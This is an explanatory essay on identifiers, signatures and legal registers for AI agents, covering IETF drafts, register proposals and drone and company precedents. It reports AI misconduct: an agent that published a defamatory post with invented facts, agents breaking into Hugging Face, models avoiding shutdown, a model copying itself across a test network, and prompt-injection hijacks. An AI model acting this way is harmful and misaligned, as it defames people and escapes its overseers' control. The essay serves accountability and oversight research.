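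Shambaugh's *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me* describes an AI agent that researched his past work and published a post accusing him of prejudice and insecurity. The post presented invented details as facts. The agent ran on OpenClaw, which people install on their own computers, so no company could shut the agent down, and Shambaugh saw no practical way to find out whose computer it was on.

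Shambaugh asked the owner to contact him, anonymously if they preferred. To rule out impostors, he asked anyone claiming the AI agent to send him a unique key and then post the same key from one of the agent's accounts. That would prove control of the account without revealing a name. The owner came forward anonymously and described the project as a social experiment. They denied ordering the attack or reading it before publication, but left the agent running for six days afterwards.

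### What an ID would contain

*IDs for AI Systems* (Chan, Kolt and colleagues, 2024) proposes giving an ID to each running instance of an AI system. An instance is roughly one user's continuous session, so two people chatting with the same model are using two instances. The ID consists of an identifier, which is a unique string, and attributes, which are any useful facts about the instance. Similarly, an aircraft's tail number refers to one aircraft and can be used to look up its maintenance history.

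| Attribute | What it could tell a website |
|---|---|
| Deployer's name | Whom to contact if the AI agent malfunctions |
| System card | What the underlying system can do and how it performed in tests |
| Safety certificate | Whether an auditor has checked the system or this instance |
| Incident history | What has gone wrong before |
| Context | Whether the AI agent's instructions include an attempt to get around its safety rules |
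| Related instances | Which instance created this one, and which ones it has created |

Chan and colleagues suggest that deployers start by including in the identifier the system card, a database of incidents involving the system, and links to related instances. A record of each instance's own incidents would become more useful as AI agents run for longer.

An identifier would usually leave out the user's name, except perhaps where the stakes are high, as when a company's AI agent helps run critical infrastructure. A victim would therefore have to go through the deployer to reach the user.

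### An order of flour

Suppose the baker's deployer and the flour seller both use such a scheme. One order might go like this:

1. The baker starts a task. The deployer creates an identifier with one part for the system, which all its instances share, and another for this instance. It adds the attributes and signs the ID digitally.
2. The AI agent sends the ID to the seller's website with its order.
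3. The seller's software checks that the signature is the deployer's, that nobody has altered the ID, and that the ID belongs to the AI agent placing this order.
4. The software reads the attributes. It might accept the order, or ask for a phone call because the system has a history of ordering too much.
5. The seller keeps the ID with its records. If something goes wrong, it sends the ID to the deployer, which can find the instance, stop it and tell the baker.

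The last step would help most when an AI agent causes trouble in many places. If an agent malfunctions and spams several forums, each forum can already block its account or IP address, but the agent can move on to the next. With an ID, the deployer would receive several complaints about the same instance and could shut it down. Chan and colleagues concede that this depends on whether the deployer answers its messages.

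Website operators have the clearest reason to ask for IDs, since they have to deal with spam and bad orders. Governments want to trace fraud. Large companies and other people's AI agents may want to avoid instances that someone has tampered with.

Deployers have more mixed incentives, because a shop can use an ID to block an AI agent as easily as to admit it. Perplexity, for example, declined to label its shopping agent's traffic for Amazon. Users may also prefer agents that are hard to trace because, as Arbel and colleagues point out, even a user with no bad intentions risks being sued over what an agent does.

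Chan and colleagues expect the pressure to adopt IDs to come from the services that AI agents need. They compare IDs to the certificates behind secure websites, which became normal without a central enforcer, partly because browsers warned people about sites that lacked them. For now, they would let AI agents without IDs use most services, but with a limit on the number of requests. They think the case for IDs is strongest for large payments and for services used to contact people, such as telephone networks.

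### Which AI agent was it?

Arbel and colleagues show how confusing this question can become with an example about a home internet connection in 2030. Claude's 17 copies bring in AI agents based on other companies' models, the home's Alexa, and a fictional mapping service called MeshBoost. Three months later, the FBI arrives because the home network has been using a defence contractor's network without permission. The logs show that something identifying itself as "Claude 6.1-Agent (build 3847.20b)" approved the connection. Nobody admits to running it, and some of the other AI agents no longer exist.

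The FBI first needs thin identity, the link from an action to a responsible human or company. The agent logged as Claude might have been working for the homeowner, for MeshBoost or for a stranger, and any program could have written that name in the log. A signed ID would at least show which company had issued it, and that company might know the user.

Thin identity doesn't require investigators to decide how many AI agents there were. If all 17 copies worked for the homeowner, it makes no difference to a lawsuit against her whether they were one AI agent or 17. Investigators do have to separate AI agents that worked for different people, or they may blame the wrong person.

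This is enough to sue or prosecute the humans involved, and to find someone who can stop an AI agent. It is also enough for a licensing system in a field such as medicine, where a patient needs to know that a licensed company provides the AI agent.

Thick identity, the separation of AI agents by their lasting goals, matters for AI safety as well as penalties. Arbel and colleagues give the example of Anthropic's promise to preserve its models' weights, the numbers that training produces. Anthropic made this promise partly because some models try to avoid being shut down. The promise could reassure an AI agent whose goals belong to the model as a whole, but it might do nothing for one whose goals depend on a single conversation.

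Over a year, a deployer might replace an AI agent's model, instructions and memory one at a time, until nothing of the original is left. Goals are hard to count, partly because models from rival companies can work towards the same one. Researchers also can't reliably read a model's goals from its weights, so they must infer them from its behaviour, and two instances may behave alike for different reasons.

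Chan and colleagues avoid these problems by using bookkeeping rules that don't mention goals:

| What happens | What the deployer does |
|---|---|
| A user reopens a saved session. | It keeps the old ID, because earlier incidents may still be relevant. |
| A user asks for a second answer and continues from both. | It gives each branch its own ID, linked to the original. |
| A user combines several instances into one system. | It gives the combination a new ID, linked to those of its parts. |
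| A user trains the model further on her own data. | It changes the part of the identifier that refers to the system, and links it to the old one. |

A deployer can apply these rules only to what it sees. If someone combines two companies' models with software on her own computer, both companies may fail to notice that a new system exists. A user can also escape an instance's history by pasting the old conversation into a new session. Deployers could look for similar conversations from the same user, but Chan and colleagues think such an invasive check may be appropriate only when the stakes are high.

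Arbel and colleagues say the scheme could provide thin identity but not thick identity. That seems right, but the drawback is smaller than it sounds, because most current law requires identifying only the responsible human or company.

### What a valid signature proves

Engineers are working on a simpler identifier for bots that visit websites. A bot can currently identify itself by sending a line of text with its name, but any other bot can send the same text. Its internet address is also poor evidence of its identity, because many customers of a cloud company may share a range of addresses.

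*HTTP Message Signatures for automated traffic* (Meunier and Major, 2026) proposes that a bot sign its requests to websites. The bot's operator publishes a public key at a web address. The bot signs each request with the matching private key and includes that address. The website fetches the public key and checks the signature. It can then recognise the same bot next time, even without a prior agreement between them.

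A valid signature proves that the signer held a key published at that address. Meunier and Major state that it doesn't show who runs the bot, whether the bot is harmless or whether anyone authorised the request. A criminal can set up a web address and publish a key there as easily as a bank can.

The flour order for 50,000 dollars could therefore carry a valid signature. To check the baker's limit, the seller would need a record of what she permitted, such as a delegation token or one of Google's payment mandates.

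An ID with attributes offers more because the deployer vouches for the attributes, but the seller then has to trust the deployer. Even an honest deployer's information can be out of date. Chan and colleagues note that by April 2024 OpenAI had released new versions of GPT-4 without updating the original system card. A certificate can also become misleading if a web page hijacks the AI agent after the auditor's check. Chan and colleagues suggest that an auditor could check the agent's history for such attacks while it runs, though the auditor might then see everything the user had told the agent.

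A signature also doesn't show that software wrote a message, because a human with the key can sign too. Shambaugh estimated a 5 per cent chance that MJ Rathbun's owner had written the attack personally or prompted it in an ordinary chat session, a 20 per cent chance that the owner had directed or approved it, and a 75 per cent chance that the AI agent had acted on its own. He based this partly on the agent's account on the code-sharing site GitHub, which was active at regular intervals, day and night, for 59 hours. The attack appeared about eight hours into that period.

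Humans posing as AI agents may be common. Shambaugh cites an early Tsinghua University study, which estimated that they accounted for 54 per cent of activity on Moltbook, a social network meant for AI agents. If MJ Rathbun had signed every post, Shambaugh's estimates would probably have been much the same.

### Stolen and borrowed IDs

Someone who copies a signed request may be able to send it again. Under Meunier and Major's draft, the signature has to cover the website's name but not necessarily the page or the contents of an order. A thief could therefore attach a copied signature to a different order on the same site until the signature expired. Meunier and Major recommend an expiry of no more than 24 hours, and they let bots limit the signature to one page or add a code calculated from the contents. A website can also require a number that works only once. A flour seller would be unwise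 to accept an order without these extra protections, though they are hardly worth the trouble for a bot that reads the news.

If a thief steals a bot's secret key, the operator can publish a new key at the same web address and remove the old one. Websites will still recognise the bot, because the address is its identifier. But the thief can impersonate the bot until the operator notices the theft and websites stop using saved copies of the old key.

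People can also lend out an ID, much as an adult can buy alcohol for a teenager. The owner risks damaging the ID's reputation, which might discourage lending if that reputation is valuable. In a prompt injection, the hijacked AI agent signs the harmful request itself, so the attacker doesn't need to steal or borrow an ID.

Chan and colleagues worry that investigators will trust IDs too much. An attacker could use a baker's ID to send spam, and the baker might not have the expertise to prove that she wasn't responsible. They suggest that an ID should probably never be the only evidence against someone. This is especially important if courts start treating a valid signature as proof of who acted. They also suggest that everyone who can see a compromised ID should be able to see that it is compromised.

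### AI agents without an ID

A website can refuse an unsigned request and ask for a signature, which works well for bots that identify themselves as bots. But an AI agent that uses an ordinary browser may look like a human customer. Puzzles designed to stop software have become less reliable as AI has improved, and Chan and colleagues already regarded them as a stopgap in 2024.

Some owners run their AI agents themselves, so they have no deployer to issue an ID. If websites started to require IDs, these owners would have to use a commercial service or lose access. Chan and colleagues suggest a free, automatic service modelled on Let's Encrypt, which gives websites security certificates. But Let's Encrypt checks that an applicant controls a web address without verifying the applicant's identity. A similar service for AI agents would let a website recognise a returning agent, but it wouldn't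 have given Shambaugh the owner's name.

An AI agent with a bad reputation can also get a new ID. Meunier and Major don't try to prevent this, since their draft is for honest operators who want websites to recognise their bots. *Agent Identity Registry System* (Drake, 2026) would make new identities more expensive. At the top two of its five assurance levels, each identity needs its own security chip or hardware token, which can't be used for a second identity. AI agents without such hardware could still take part at a lower level, clearly labelled.

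This is one way to create the expensive identity that Leibo and colleagues wanted for ownerless AI agents. It might discourage a spammer who needs a million identities, but a fraudster who needs only three can buy three devices. Drake's system also doesn't require a human operator, so an AI agent could have a permanent identifier that no administrator could revoke, and its victims could still have nobody to sue.

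### Privacy

An identifier can reveal a lot about a user even if it doesn't contain her name. If the baker's AI agent shows the same ID to a flour seller, a pharmacy and a political forum, they could compare records and learn about her health and opinions, much as advertisers use cookies to follow people between websites. The times and details in an incident report could also help someone work out who she is.

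The deployer may keep a database linking IDs to customers, which hackers could steal or a government could demand. Chan and colleagues also fear that companies will add information about users to IDs and rank people by it. Some customers could then lose access to services because they resembled people who had committed fraud. Advertisers or political campaigns could target particular AI agents and try to influence what they recommend to their users.

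One proposed answer is selective disclosure, in which the seller would learn that an AI agent had a valid certificate, but only the authorities could learn whose it was. It would still be hard to stop an organisation from passing on a name it had legitimately obtained.

Deployers could also replace identifiers often, which would make tracking harder, but incident histories would then be short and websites would have trouble recognising an AI agent that had misbehaved before. For shopping, a reasonable compromise would be to use a new identifier for each task and have the deployer keep a private record linking it to the user. The seller could report a bad order and the deployer could look up the baker, but shops could not use the identifiers to track her.

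If all of a company's bots sign with the same web address, as Meunier and Major's draft allows, the signature reveals much less about individual users. It is also less useful, because a website that blocks the address after one customer's AI agent causes trouble also blocks every other customer's agent.

Users may eventually have little choice about adopting IDs. Chan and colleagues expect that AI agents with IDs could deal mainly with each other, which would put people who refused IDs at a severe disadvantage.

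### Standards in late 2026

Much of the technical work is happening at the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which writes many of the internet's standards. Anyone can submit a draft there, and it lapses after six months unless someone updates or replaces it. Working groups develop the standards, and a draft has more support once one of them adopts it.

| Draft | Status | What it offers |
|---|---|---|
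| Meunier and Major | Adopted by a working group | Signed requests from bots |
| Kasselman and colleagues | Adopted by a working group and replaced by a new version | Advice on using existing standards to identify and authorise AI agents |
| Signature Agent Card | An individual proposal as of May 2026 | A file describing a bot |
| Drake | One author's proposal as of October 2026 | Permanent identifiers, some tied to hardware |

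Meunier works at Cloudflare, which handles traffic for many websites, and Major works at Google. The charter of their working group, the IETF's *Web Bot Auth*, covers bots whose operators want to prove that the bots belong to a particular company or product. Some operators haven't waited for a final standard. Meunier and Major say that bots in use still send signatures in an older format, and they let websites accept it.

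The second draft, *AI Agent Authentication and Authorization* (Kasselman, Lombardo and colleagues, 2026), applies OAuth and existing workload identity standards to AI agents without defining a new protocol. Its contributors come from OpenAI, Amazon Web Services and the identity company Okta, among others.

The Signature Agent Card comes closest to the attributes that Chan and colleagues proposed. Under the IETF's *Registry and Signature Agent card* (2026), a bot's operator would publish its identity, its purpose, how often it expects to make requests, and its keys. That would help a website manage its traffic, but it would be less help to someone deciding whether to trust an AI agent with money, because the operator writes the description and has little reason to mention past accidents.

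### What an ID could have done for Shambaugh

Shambaugh needed only thin identity. If he had known the owner's name, or which company had it, he could have asked someone to stop the AI agent straight away. The owner had switched between models from several companies, so none of them saw everything the AI agent was doing. But if one of them had attached its ID to the post, that company could probably have looked up the owner's account. Shambaugh might have needed a court order to get the name, and the search would have failed if the post had come from a model running on the owner's own computer.

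GitHub could also have asked for an ID, since the AI agent submitted its code there. The request might have worked because the account was openly an AI agent's, but an owner who expected trouble could have registered it as a human's.

An ID wouldn't have shown whether the owner ordered the attack. Shambaugh thinks this distinction is fairly unimportant, because one person with a hundred AI agents could harass thousands of people, whether by giving orders or by failing to supervise. But it could matter a lot in a defamation case, since an owner who ordered a false attack is much easier to hold liable than one who never saw it. The best evidence would be the owner's messages to the AI agent, and a court can order someone to hand those over only if it knows who the owner is.

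## Should AI agents have to be registered?

Scott Shambaugh needed the name of someone who could switch off the AI agent that was attacking him. An identifier would have helped only if the company that issued it had been willing to look up the owner. A register is a list, kept or recognised by a government, that connects each identifier to a responsible person.

Registration makes a car's number plate useful. The plate itself is only an identifier, which anyone could paint, but a public agency records who is responsible for each plate, issues one only after the owner has met certain conditions, and can cancel it later.

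Hadfield (2026) explains in *Legal Infrastructure for Transformative AI Governance* that lawsuits also depend on registers. Someone who sues an American company can look up its registered name and the person it has appointed to receive legal papers, without having to track down the shareholders. AI agents have no such register, so the flour seller could hold a validly signed order and still not know where to send the papers.

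A register would matter less when a well-known company runs the AI agent. Investigators didn't need one to trace the agents that broke into Hugging Face to OpenAI, according to Hadfield, Hendrycks and Wu (2026), and California sued OpenAI in November. Cases are harder when the principal is hidden or doesn't exist, as in Legal Theory Blog's *Boddy et al. on a Charter of the AI Forest* (2026). A register could make it difficult for an agent without a principal to do business.

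### How the proposals differ

Gillian Hadfield, a professor at Johns Hopkins University, helped write two of the main proposals. In her own article she argues for public registration required by law. But her later article with Hendrycks and Wu, which came out of a workshop of 25 people from universities, AI companies and regulators, describes a private register that could start without new legislation.

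In *Agents, Inc*, Werbach draws on company law to propose legal protection for deployers in return for registration. Arbel and colleagues propose the A-corp, a registered company run by AI agents. *Law at the Speed of AI* (Blycha, Myint and colleagues, 2026) proposes the broadest scheme, which would register every AI agent that does anything of consequence, together with the data it uses.

| Proposal | What goes on the register | Who must register | Who checks | What outsiders see | Main sanction |
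|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hadfield | The AI agent and, if the law makes a person liable for it, that person | Any AI agent active in the market | Whoever deals with the agent | Whom to sue, and where to send the papers | The agent loses its registration. |
| Hadfield and colleagues | The AI agent, its principal and a profile | Nobody, at first | Other parties, if they want to | An identifier that doesn't reveal the principal | Others can refuse to deal with the agent. |
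| Werbach | An identifier, with more detail at higher tiers | Deployers that want the legal protection | Insurers, courts and trading partners | The details for the agent's tier | The deployer can lose its bond or its protection. |
| Arbel and colleagues | The A-corp, its owners, its keys and its agents' limits | AI agents that take significant public actions | Businesses and platforms | The company and what its agents may do | A business that didn't check could share liability. |
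| Blycha and colleagues | The AI agent, its data and the responsible person | Whoever answers for the agent | Software, before each important act | A record without names | Other organisations' software refuses the agent. |

Werbach's lowest tier gives an AI agent only a unique identifier. In the middle tier, as Blycha and colleagues describe it, the entry also lists the agent's function, its deployer, the data it may use and how independently it acts. At the top tier, the deployer adds a surety bond, which guarantees claimants payment up to a fixed sum, and an agreed procedure for disputes.

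Hoel and Aguirre also want AI systems registered and their decisions readable in court, so that nobody can use an AI as a liability shield. A register alone would not make the decisions readable, because a list of owners does not record why an AI agent did something.

Arbel and colleagues make the fullest case for compulsory registration. They expect many businesses to prefer registered AI agents anyway, because registration gives them a company to sue. But the tenant burned by the baker's oven never chose to deal with an AI agent, so she had no chance to ask whether it was registered. An agent can also falsely claim to be registered. Money launderers would rather not know whom they are dealing with, and some honest businesses would avoid asking for fear of losing customers. Arbel and colleagues would therefore place a legal duty on both sides. They estimate that checking an agent's registration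 would take less than a third of a second.

The duty to check also gives a regulator power. If every bank and shop has to look up an AI agent before dealing with it, cancelling its registration stops most of its business at once. Hadfield calls this an "off-switch". The voluntary version has no such switch, because anyone may ignore it. Hadfield notes that a private scheme can manage relations only among its participants. That leaves out the rival flour supplier, which had no part in the transaction.

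Deciding how much of the register to publish is harder. Arbel and colleagues suggest that the register could show what each AI agent may buy, up to what price and until what date. But a seller that can see a limit of $5,000 has little reason to quote much less. It would be safer to let sellers check only whether an agent may spend a particular amount.

The same article would tie AI agents publicly to known humans, but it also compares the agent's credential to a credit card, which doesn't normally reveal everything about the cardholder to the merchant. This comparison fails on privacy if anyone can look up the company and find its owner. Hadfield and colleagues avoid this problem by proposing that the register keep the owner's name and release it only on request or through a legal process.

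None of these designs determines who is liable for what an agent does. Hadfield and Koh (2025), in *An Economy of AI Agents*, consider registering each AI agent to one person who is accountable for everything it does. They point out that few laws hold people liable for what they could neither foresee nor control. The register could still show a claimant whom to sue, and a court could then decide whether that person owes anything.

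### What existing registers show

Company registers work fairly well, mainly because people want what registration gives them. A British company doesn't exist until Companies House, the national registrar, has registered it. Until then, the owners have no limited liability and can't open a bank account in its name. If the company stops filing its annual documents, the registrar can strike it off the register, and its property passes to the Crown. More than nine in ten of Britain's roughly five million companies keep their accounts up to date.

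A complete register can still contain false information. In 2018 Global Witness, an anti-corruption group, found more than 4,000 children under two listed as owners of British companies. Companies House then had little power to question what people told it. Parliament has since given it more power, and in November 2025 it began requiring directors to prove their identity. A register of AI agents without such checks would not have helped Shambaugh, because the owner of the agent that attacked him could have registered under any name.

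The United States tried to set up a separate register of who owns its companies. The Corporate Transparency Act of 2021 required most small companies to report their beneficial owners to the Treasury, which expected about 32 million to file. Failing to file could bring penalties of about $600 a day and up to two years in prison. Only about a third had filed by early December 2024, when a federal court in Texas halted the scheme a few weeks before the main deadline. In March 2025 the Treasury exempted every company formed in the United States, so the requirement now covers only foreign companies that register to do business there.

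Some of the missing companies would no doubt have filed at the last minute. But owners got nothing in return for filing, and no customer or supplier would ask for proof that they had filed. Heavy penalties probably don't make up for this lack of incentive when millions of small businesses have never heard of the rule and the government may drop it.

Drones resemble AI agents in that they are cheap and their owners are often out of sight. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) began requiring owners to register small drones in December 2015. Nearly 300,000 owners registered in the first 30 days, while the FAA was refunding the five-dollar fee. A court struck down the rule for hobbyists in 2017, and Congress restored it later that year. The register had about 790,000 entries by late 2024, but nobody knows how many drones are missing from it.

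The registration rule exempts hobbyists' drones that weigh less than 250 grams. In 2019 DJI, the largest drone manufacturer, launched one that weighed 249 grams. If a law on AI agents applied only above a certain spending limit or model size, developers would probably design agents to stay just below it.

The FAA later added Remote ID, which requires a drone to broadcast an identifier and the positions of the drone and its controls. Anyone nearby can receive the signal, but only the authorities can match it to a name. The FAA made manufacturers build the equipment into new drones, so buyers now comply with little effort, but enforcement has been weak. In June 2024 the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, found that local police knew little about Remote ID and that the FAA had no quick way to give them owners' details.

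The EU's database of high-risk AI systems is the closest thing to an AI register in the West. Providers must register themselves and their systems before selling the systems for sensitive purposes such as hiring or credit scoring, or face a fine of up to €15 million or 3 per cent of worldwide turnover. Most of the database is meant to be public. There is little evidence about compliance because the high-risk rules were not due to apply until August 2026, and in November 2025 the European Commission proposed delaying them until as late as December 2027.

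Blycha and colleagues think most AI agents probably fall outside the high-risk list. The baker's agent certainly would. An entry also covers only a type of system and its provider, so nobody could tell from it which customer's agent had placed an order.

### What governments have proposed

The most direct proposal is Senator Warner's AI AGENT Act. According to DLA Piper (2026), the bill would require consumer AI agents to register with the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the main American consumer protection agency, before acting for a user. Forkast reports that Warner introduced the bill as S.5051 on 21 July 2026, after a discussion draft in June, and that the FTC could impose civil penalties.

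The bill also gives deployers a strong reason to register. Large platforms would have to let a registered AI agent use their services "on the same terms as a user" (Davis Wright Tremaine, 2026). Forkast puts the threshold at 50 million users. If Perplexity registered its shopping agent, Amazon would find it much harder to block. Senator Mark Warner's office (2026) presents the bill partly as a way to stop a few large companies from dominating the market.

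This is close to how company registers work, where registering brings a valuable right. It should work well for commercial shopping agents, but it gives someone whose AI agent harasses strangers no reason to register.

US Representative Josh Gottheimer has proposed something narrower. Under his bill, described in Axios' *New bill cracks down on AI agents after Hugging Face breach* (2026), the National Institute of Standards and Technology would have a year to write security standards for organisations that use AI agents. Each organisation would keep a continuous, machine-readable inventory of its agents, along with logs that nobody can alter. The inventory would help a company find agents that employees had set up without permission, but outsiders couldn't consult it.

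Among the states, Delaware would register AI-run companies, but only those that choose to join its proposed trial.

China has gone further in practice. Since 2022, companies have had to file details of algorithms that can influence public opinion, and since 2023 they have had to do the same for public chatbots and similar services. The national internet regulator had accepted 346 generative AI services by the end of March 2025. App stores help enforce the rules. In 2023, Apple removed many chatbot apps from its Chinese store and told developers that they needed a permit. But the filings cover services, not each AI agent that a customer runs.

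Singapore has relied on guidance, including a voluntary framework for AI agents that its government published in January 2026. It also has a widely used digital identity for businesses, and a register could link AI agents to it. Blycha and colleagues surveyed national identity schemes, including those of Singapore, India and the EU, and found that none yet covers AI agents.

### Who would stay off the register?

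People who run AI agents on downloadable models can choose not to register them. Blycha and colleagues reply that an unregistered agent would still need money, data and computing power, and that providers would refuse to supply them. They apply this even to an agent that copies itself without permission. In a simplified test by Anthropic, where each machine was trivial to break into, an openly available model spread to all eight computers in a network in four out of five trials, and such copies would not be on the register.

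The reply is reasonable about trade, but a copy that steals its computing power doesn't need to trade. Blycha and colleagues accept that their scheme wouldn't stop a break-in. They also argue for registering AI agents from the start, because each unregistered agent that people deploy weakens the threat of refusal.

Businesses also have to be able to tell when a customer is an AI agent. Arbel and colleagues promise that humans who buy things for themselves would face no new checks. That is hard to reconcile with the duty they put on businesses, because an unregistered agent can use an ordinary browser and pass for its owner. The duty is easy to avoid if shops may take customers at their word, but otherwise every customer has to prove that they are human. This seems to be the most serious problem with a general duty, and none of the proposals really solves it.

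Large numbers of short-lived AI agents are less of a problem for a register that lists A-corps instead of individual copies of a model. If ten million people each started a task that used 18 copies, a register of copies would gain 180 million entries in a day, nearly all of them useless by the evening. An A-corp would register once and issue tokens to its copies, much as an American hobbyist puts one registration number on all her drones. The number of checks shouldn't be an obstacle either, since browsers already verify billions of website certificates a day.

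If a deployer registers once rather than separately for each agent, removing it from the register because one agent misbehaves would cut off all its customers. A regulator might hesitate to do that, so the register would need a way to suspend a single agent or one version of it.

A related difficulty is deciding how long to keep records of misconduct. Hadfield and Koh ask whether an AI agent that broke a contract by accident should go on a permanent blacklist. They cite some economic models in which lasting records sustain cooperation and others in which erasing old records makes people better off. British law bans unfit company directors for between two and fifteen years. For software, it would make more sense to end the ban when the developer has fixed the fault and someone independent has checked the fix.

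The cost to small developers depends on what registration requires. A form and a five-dollar fee would deter hardly anyone, but a bond might. Surety companies often charge 1 to 3 per cent a year, so a reliable business might pay 500 to 1,500 dollars a year for a 50,000-dollar bond. Surety companies could easily charge more for AI agents, since they have few past losses to base a price on. Werbach's tiers deal with this fairly well, because a student testing an agent could stay at the bottom tier.

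Privacy is a harder objection, because a complete register would tell the government who runs which AI agents. Hadfield and colleagues' proposal would hide the owner's name from outsiders and could leave sensitive details with a neutral third party. Blycha and colleagues want a registrar that is independent of AI companies and owes duties to a court or regulator. These measures protect owners from businesses that want to identify them, but much less from a government that can change the registrar's rules.

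The power to remove agents from the register could also be used for censorship. China's filing system already requires a chatbot to give acceptable answers on political subjects before it is listed. A democratic government might be tempted to add its own conditions once nearly all online business depended on the register. At a minimum, an agent's owner would need to be told why its registration was cancelled and have a quick appeal to a court.

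Owners could also avoid a country's rules by registering their AI agents abroad, as many shipowners do with their ships. Shipowners may register in almost any country, and Liberia, Panama and the Marshall Islands now hold more than 40 per cent of the world's fleet by capacity. Arbel and colleagues hope that countries will recognise each other's registers if these meet minimum standards. A country could instead rely less on trust, as ports do when they inspect foreign ships, which they can detain if unsafe, whatever flag they fly. It could require its own banks and cloud companies to refuse AI agents from registers that don't verify owners.

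### A general duty or a limited one

Arbel and colleagues offer a lighter version that would apply only to high-risk fields such as finance, health care and critical infrastructure. It could also cover activities in which AI agents can injure strangers, such as driving. This limited duty would be far easier to enforce because licensed firms run most of these fields and are used to checking whom they deal with.

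Registration would add less in banks and hospitals, because a bank already knows whose account an AI agent is using and a hospital generally knows who supplied its software. The main benefit there would be the ability to shut out a faulty agent everywhere at once, which no single bank or hospital can do. Registration could also be conditional on training and testing. Hadfield and Koh compare this to the licences that lawyers need, and suggest special training for AI agents that work in law, finance or infrastructure.

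But a limited duty would miss the cases in which victims most often have nobody to sue. It would not cover Shambaugh's attacker, which wrote code and blog posts, or the baker's AI agent, which defamed the rival on a trade forum. A general duty would formally cover both, but it would rely on every small website to check its visitors. The American experience with company owners also suggests that most people would ignore it.

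Attaching the duty to particular acts may work better than attaching it to whole industries. Hadfield and colleagues suggest stricter identification for AI agents that want to open bank accounts, rent AI chips or synthesise biological materials. Renting computing power looks like the best place to start, because most AI agents need it, including those with no owner, and relatively few companies sell it in large amounts. The law could require those companies to check the register and fine them if they didn't, much as the FAA relied on drone manufacturers.

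Under such a rule the baker wouldn't have to register anything herself. Her deployer would register when it rented its servers, and the flour seller could find it afterwards if the order carried the deployer's identifier. The rival could find the deployer only if the forum had asked for an identifier before publishing the post. If the baker ran a downloaded model on a computer in her own shop, she would never pass through a checkpoint.
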